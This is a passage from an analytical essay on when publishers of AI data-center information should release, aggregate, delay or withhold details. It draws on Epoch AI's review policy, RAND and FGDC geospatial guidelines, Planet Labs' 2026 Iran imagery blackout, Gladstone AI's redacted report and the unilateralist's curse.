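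The proposal also depends on an agreement under which both governments already have auditors in each other's data centers. No such agreement exists, so publishers today cannot count on a rival to be equally open. Even this proposal would keep model weights secret, on the grounds that they would do too much harm in the wrong hands. The same reasoning supports publishing a site's total capacity while withholding its detailed layout.

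## How publishers decide what to release, blur, delay or withhold

In 2022, three years before Epoch AI opened its data center hub, a reader asked in an online discussion how the institute avoided adding to the hype about ever larger AI models. An Epoch AI researcher replied that staff announced what they planned to publish, and any colleague could object. The staff would then discuss the objection and hold the work back if they concluded that its harm outweighed its benefits. If they could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They also shared some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

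The researcher recalled three in-depth discussions, none of which had substantively changed a publication. In at least three other cases, though, the staff had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. So most of the caution came before anyone objected. These numbers are small and come from memory, and outsiders can't easily check them because a list of dropped projects would draw attention to the topics the staff wanted to avoid. One participant in the discussion thought it was wrong to ask an organization about such projects, since it might have to lie, but later decided that this was overthinking.

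The researcher also argued for more openness, and thought people working on AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such questions. But the researcher thought Epoch AI was still responsible for considering how its work could do harm.

This policy suited a small institute that wrote about trends. It relied on the staff's judgment and gave them no specific questions to ask about mapped buildings. Epoch AI does not seem to have published a newer policy. The hub's documentation explains how Epoch AI finds sites and estimates their power, but doesn't mention a security review. In practice, the institute has become more open, going from hiding the names of Chinese systems in 2025 to naming Chinese sites in 2026.

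Epoch AI would find it hard to reverse that choice because anyone may download and share the hub's data. Epoch AI could stop updating an entry but could not recall the copies.

### Tests for maps after September 11

Publishers of maps faced a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when some US agencies cut off public access to geographic data that they feared terrorists might use. Two federal mapping agencies asked the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, how much that data would really help an attacker. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *Mapping the Risks*, proposed three tests:

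- **Usefulness.** Would the information help someone choose and find a target, or plan an attack on it?
- **Uniqueness.** Could an attacker get it elsewhere, for example from another map or by looking at the site?
- **Benefits and costs.** How much security would a restriction bring, and what would it cost everyone else?

*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (2004) summarizes a study in which researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% of the datasets (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most six) looked both useful and unique. The researchers found none that were essential to an attacker.

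Public data was more useful for choosing a target than for planning an attack. Planning requires current details of a site's interior and security, which owners don't normally publish. Baker and colleagues expected attackers to get these details by watching the site, reading trade journals or talking to people who knew that kind of facility.

The low percentages are less reassuring for AI data centers. The study was mainly about terrorists, who can choose among thousands of targets and settle for the easiest. A state that wanted to reduce a rival's AI compute would have far fewer sites to choose from and would care which were largest. Epoch AI's hub was designed to show this, so it is more like the six datasets than the other 623.

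A year later the Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates mapping across the US government, turned similar tests into a procedure. FGDC's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) has 14 steps, which come down to six questions:

1. Did your organization originate the data? If not, follow the originator's instructions. If there are none, presume that no restrictions apply.
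2. Is the data useful for choosing a target or for planning an attack? If not, release it.
3. Is the sensitive information unique to this data? If not, release it.
4. Do the security costs outweigh the benefits to society? If not, release it.
5. Could you change the data so that the risk falls and the public still benefits? If so, and if you have the authority, change it and go back to question 2.
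6. If changing it won't work, do you have the authority to restrict it? If so, decide who may see it and on what terms.

The order of the questions favors release, since a publisher must answer yes to questions 2, 3 and 4 before it may change anything. FGDC also warns that security officials may overestimate the risk from geographic data and overlook other sources of the same information. It advises publishers to consult these officials and ask users what they would lose, but to make the decision themselves.

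The guidelines focus on specific and timely details about a facility, including how important it is to a larger system, and don't treat its existence or general layout as sensitive. In one example, which closely resembles the problem with compute data, a public dataset shows that one plant stores 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and another only 20 pounds. An attacker could use the amounts to pick the plant with more of the chemical, but people who live nearby also have a good reason to know them. The committee asks whether telling neighbors only that the chemical is there would be enough, and leaves the answer to the publisher.

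### One imagined entry

Suppose a nonprofit has compiled an entry on a data center outside a small town. The site has 300 MW of IT power and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which gives it the computing power of about 362,000 H100s. The nonprofit has also guessed which AI company rents the chips, and has found a drawing of the interior in a permit file on the county's website.

| Fact | Useful to an attacker? | Unique? | Do the costs outweigh the benefits? | Result |
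|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town and owner | Yes, to find the site | No, the company announced them | Question doesn't arise | Release |
| Construction dates | Slightly | No, free images show them | Question doesn't arise | Release |
| 362,000 H100e | Yes, to judge its importance | Yes, among free sources | Probably not in peacetime | Release, review in a conflict |
| Likely user of the chips | Yes, to direct espionage | Yes, if the nonprofit inferred it | Close | Depends on who needs it |
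| Interior drawing | Yes, to plan an attack | No, the county posted it | Question doesn't arise | Release |

The last result looks wrong given the net-value account in the previous section, which weighed strongly against publishing a detailed layout. But it follows from the guidelines, because the county originated the drawing and attached no restrictions, so the nonprofit wouldn't reach question 2.

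The tests go wrong here because they check only whether information is available elsewhere, not how much publishing it would help an attacker. A drawing deep in a county's permit files is public, but few people will find it. Publishing the same drawing beside a ranking of the country's largest data centers would save an attacker a long search.

A compiler can avoid this result by treating the whole entry as new data. FGDC similarly recommends that an organization that combines datasets test the combined dataset and consult the originators of any sensitive parts. The nonprofit would then reach question 5 and could leave out the drawing while still reporting how many buildings the permit allows.

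Changing the compute figure is harder. As at Huawei's site, rounding it to 400,000 H100e would hide almost nothing, because Epoch AI's usual margin of error already runs from 259,000 to 507,000. Readers could still see that the site was one of the largest. To hide its rank, Epoch AI would have to use a very wide category, such as "more than 100,000 H100e", which would also cover Colossus 2, the largest site by compute. Voters then couldn't see how much of the country's compute was in a few places.

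Whether to name the company using the site depends on the source of the name. If the AI company has announced that it rents the site, publishing its name reveals nothing new. If the nonprofit is guessing, a wrong name could mislead the public as well as a spy. The nonprofit could leave the name out of the entry and add the site to a published total for the company, which would still help readers who want to know how much compute each company controls.

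### Planet Labs' blackout

Neither RAND's tests nor the committee's guidelines say much about what to do when a war changes the answers. Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, had to decide this in 2026. It photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, and journalists had used its pictures from the first days of the war with Iran. *Blind Spots* (2026), in the journalism magazine CJR, describes how the company tightened its rules three times in a month:

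| Date | Restriction | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Four-day delay for new images | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| March 11 | Fourteen-day delay | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | No release until further notice, with exceptions case by case | The conflict region, back to about March 9 |

In March, Planet said that it had consulted experts inside and outside government but had made the decision itself (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, The Spokesman-Review). In April, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the region. Vantor, one of its main competitors, said nobody had contacted it (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Vantor was already applying its own policy, which lets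 it limit who may order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating.

The four-day and fourteen-day delays had a clear purpose, since aircraft and ships move and an old picture is little help in targeting them. The indefinite hold is harder to justify. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem, and guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. One could reply that Iran could still learn from a two-week-old picture of a damaged hangar whether its strike had worked, because buildings don't move.

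That reply is weaker because Iran had its own images and did not depend on American ones. Washington Post reporters used the Iranian images to count the damage to American bases. They located 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free European images, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt about whether the Iranian images were genuine.

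The restrictions hinder journalists most in the first days after a strike, when governments give conflicting accounts. A missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28 and killed about 175 people. Planet had not yet imposed a delay, and news organizations used its images to show that the missile was probably American. President Trump denied it, but news outlets later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat said a two-week delay mainly reduces investigators' certainty early on. The indefinite hold did more damage, and several reporters told CJR about stories it had kept them from doing.

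The government got this result without giving an order. American satellite companies need a federal license, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power. Since 2020 it has committed in its rules to limiting any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A voluntary request apparently carries no such limits, but it is difficult to refuse. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times opinion piece, the US government is these companies' largest customer.

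The restrictions have eased slowly. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but by November Planet had only partly restored them. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists some of the work that the restrictions disrupted, including monitoring Iran's nuclear program and assessing refugees' needs. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

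The blackout may also have affected data on AI compute. Apollo Mapping, an image reseller that has supplied pictures for Epoch AI's map, wrote in October in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that over the previous six months it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of much of the Middle East and some places in Europe and North America, though the closed zones had recently shrunk a good deal. This could explain why the newest image in Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE was still a year old in late November. If so, the blackout, which was meant to protect troops, also kept the public from checking on construction at the site.

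### A report in two versions

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, released a report arguing that Chinese spies could get into every leading AI data center and that saboteurs could disable one cheaply. The firm redacted the details of the attacks from the public version. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the full version had circulated in the White House in the preceding weeks.

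Readers of the public version could still follow the main argument. They learned, for example, that an attack costing as little as $20,000 might put a $2 billion data center out of service for six months to a year, but not how to carry it out. Legislators can ask whether the government should set security standards without knowing the method, which is the detail an attacker needs most.

However, the redactions left readers unable to judge whether the report's claims were true. The report drew on a former OpenAI researcher's account of two weaknesses that could let a spy steal the company's models, one of which had reportedly gone unaddressed for months after someone raised it internally. OpenAI replied that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed out of date. An independent expert who had read the full version could have helped by stating publicly which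 claims were true.

Redaction did not remove the attention hazard, because readers who know that a cheap and damaging attack exists have a reason to look for it. Gladstone AI evidently thought the warning was worth that risk, which is reasonable if data center owners can fix the problem faster than attackers can find it. But Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, feared that dozens of sites could never be brought up to the necessary standard. If so, the warning would mainly help protect sites not yet built.

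Gladstone AI could have briefed officials and published nothing. That would have kept nearly all the information from rivals, unless they had spies among the officials, but the public would not have known about the problem, and no one outside could have asked what the officials did about it. The White House did not respond when Time asked for comment.

### What each measure costs

| Measure | What the public loses | What a rival loses |
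|---|---|---|
| Aggregation (totals only) | Checks on single sites | The ranking of sites |
| Rounding | Some precision, and links to sources if these go too | Very little about a site's size |
| Delay | Timely checks on official claims | Current positions and recent changes |
| Tiered access | Free use by anyone who fails the vetting or never applies | The full data, if the vetting works |
| Redaction | The means to check a claim | The details needed to act on it |
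| Private briefing | Everything, including the chance to question officials | Everything, unless it has spies among the readers |

Aggregation protects single sites only if readers can't work backward from the totals. Suppose a publisher gives nothing but each company's total compute, updated monthly, and one company's total rises from 2.00 million to 2.36 million H100e. If local news reports that the company opened one data center that month, a reader can subtract and get the new site's size:

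2.36 million − 2.00 million = 360,000 H100e

Annual totals would be safer for a company that opens several sites a year, although legislators would then be working with older figures.

Delaying publication conceals much less about data centers than about aircraft. Most sites take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a two-week delay is less than 3% of the construction time. A publisher would have to wait a year or more to hide a new site's size, and by then investors and journalists would have lost the chance to check whether construction was on schedule. A short delay could still make sense during a war, when a recent image might show whether a damaged site was working again.

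Tiered access gives the public a reduced version of the data and vetted users the full one. FGDC describes several levels, the loosest open to anyone who gives a name and accepts limits on sharing, and the strictest open only to emergency services. Vetting takes staff, which a nonprofit may not have, and a rival can apply through a front company. The publisher also gains power over its critics, since it decides who may check its work. If a public body shares data with one outside group, others may be able to demand it under freedom of information laws.

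Charging for access to data is a poor substitute for vetting the people who request it. Most residents and small newspapers cannot afford a commercial database like SemiAnalysis's, but an intelligence service easily could.

Publishers can also undermine a safeguard by applying it clumsily. FGDC notes that a visibly blurred patch on an image may draw attention to the sensitive area. It also tells publishers never to insert false information. That advice is especially important for compute estimates, because a reader who found one invented number would have reason to doubt the rest.

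A publisher can release a withheld figure later but can't take back one it has already released. This favors caution when a publisher is unsure, but delay can also make a figure less useful to residents, who can do the most with it before officials approve a project.

### When the least cautious publisher decides

All these measures fail if someone else publishes the same facts. Suppose that five publishers each have the drawing from the imagined entry, and each estimates the net value of releasing it:

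−8, −5, −3, −1, +2

The average is −3, so as a group they think release would do harm. But the fifth publisher thinks it would do good and releases the drawing, so the other four can no longer keep it secret. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who makes the most optimistic mistake decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well.

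The risk grows with the number of publishers. If releasing a fact would be harmful, and each publisher has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, then:

Chance that at least one releases it = 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>

| Publishers who have the fact (n) | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

If the five publishers agreed to release the fact only when at least three were in favor, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to about 1%. Real publishers read the same news and share some biases, so their mistakes are not fully independent and a vote would help less than this.

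Giving every publisher a veto would create the opposite problem. If a fact was worth releasing and each of five publishers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Epoch AI's 2022 policy avoided this among its own staff because an objection only started a discussion. Epoch also sought outside advice in disputed cases, which gave it some protection against its own optimism, but only if the advisers were willing to disagree.

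Publishers could agree on a short list of things that none of them will publish, such as interior drawings and security arrangements, and leave the rest to each publisher's judgment. For facts not on the list, a publisher could ask the others whether they already have the information and why they have not released it. If none of them has released it, that is some evidence of risk, unless they never noticed the fact or wanted to sell it. A drawback of asking is that more people learn the fact exists.

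FGDC recommends that organizations with similar data consult each other about safeguards, reasoning that a safeguard works only if all of them adopt it. Consultation is most practical when few publishers have the information. A handful of satellite companies could agree to delay their best images, but nobody could organize everyone who can compile public records, especially now that AI agents do much of the work. Withholding facts that any of fifty people could assemble in an afternoon would achieve little.

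Even a small group may not include everyone who matters. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that everyone wants the same result and one of them misjudges it. A Chinese company that sells images of American bases may have judged its own interests correctly, and an appeal for caution would not change its mind.

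The 2026 blackout also shows a danger in letting a government coordinate restrictions. A single request to all American providers could stop the least cautious company from deciding for the rest, but the government that made the request was fighting the war, and earlier images had revealed more damage to its bases than it had admitted. An agreement among publishers would be less open to such abuse if each restriction had an end date and someone outside the government decided whether to renew it.
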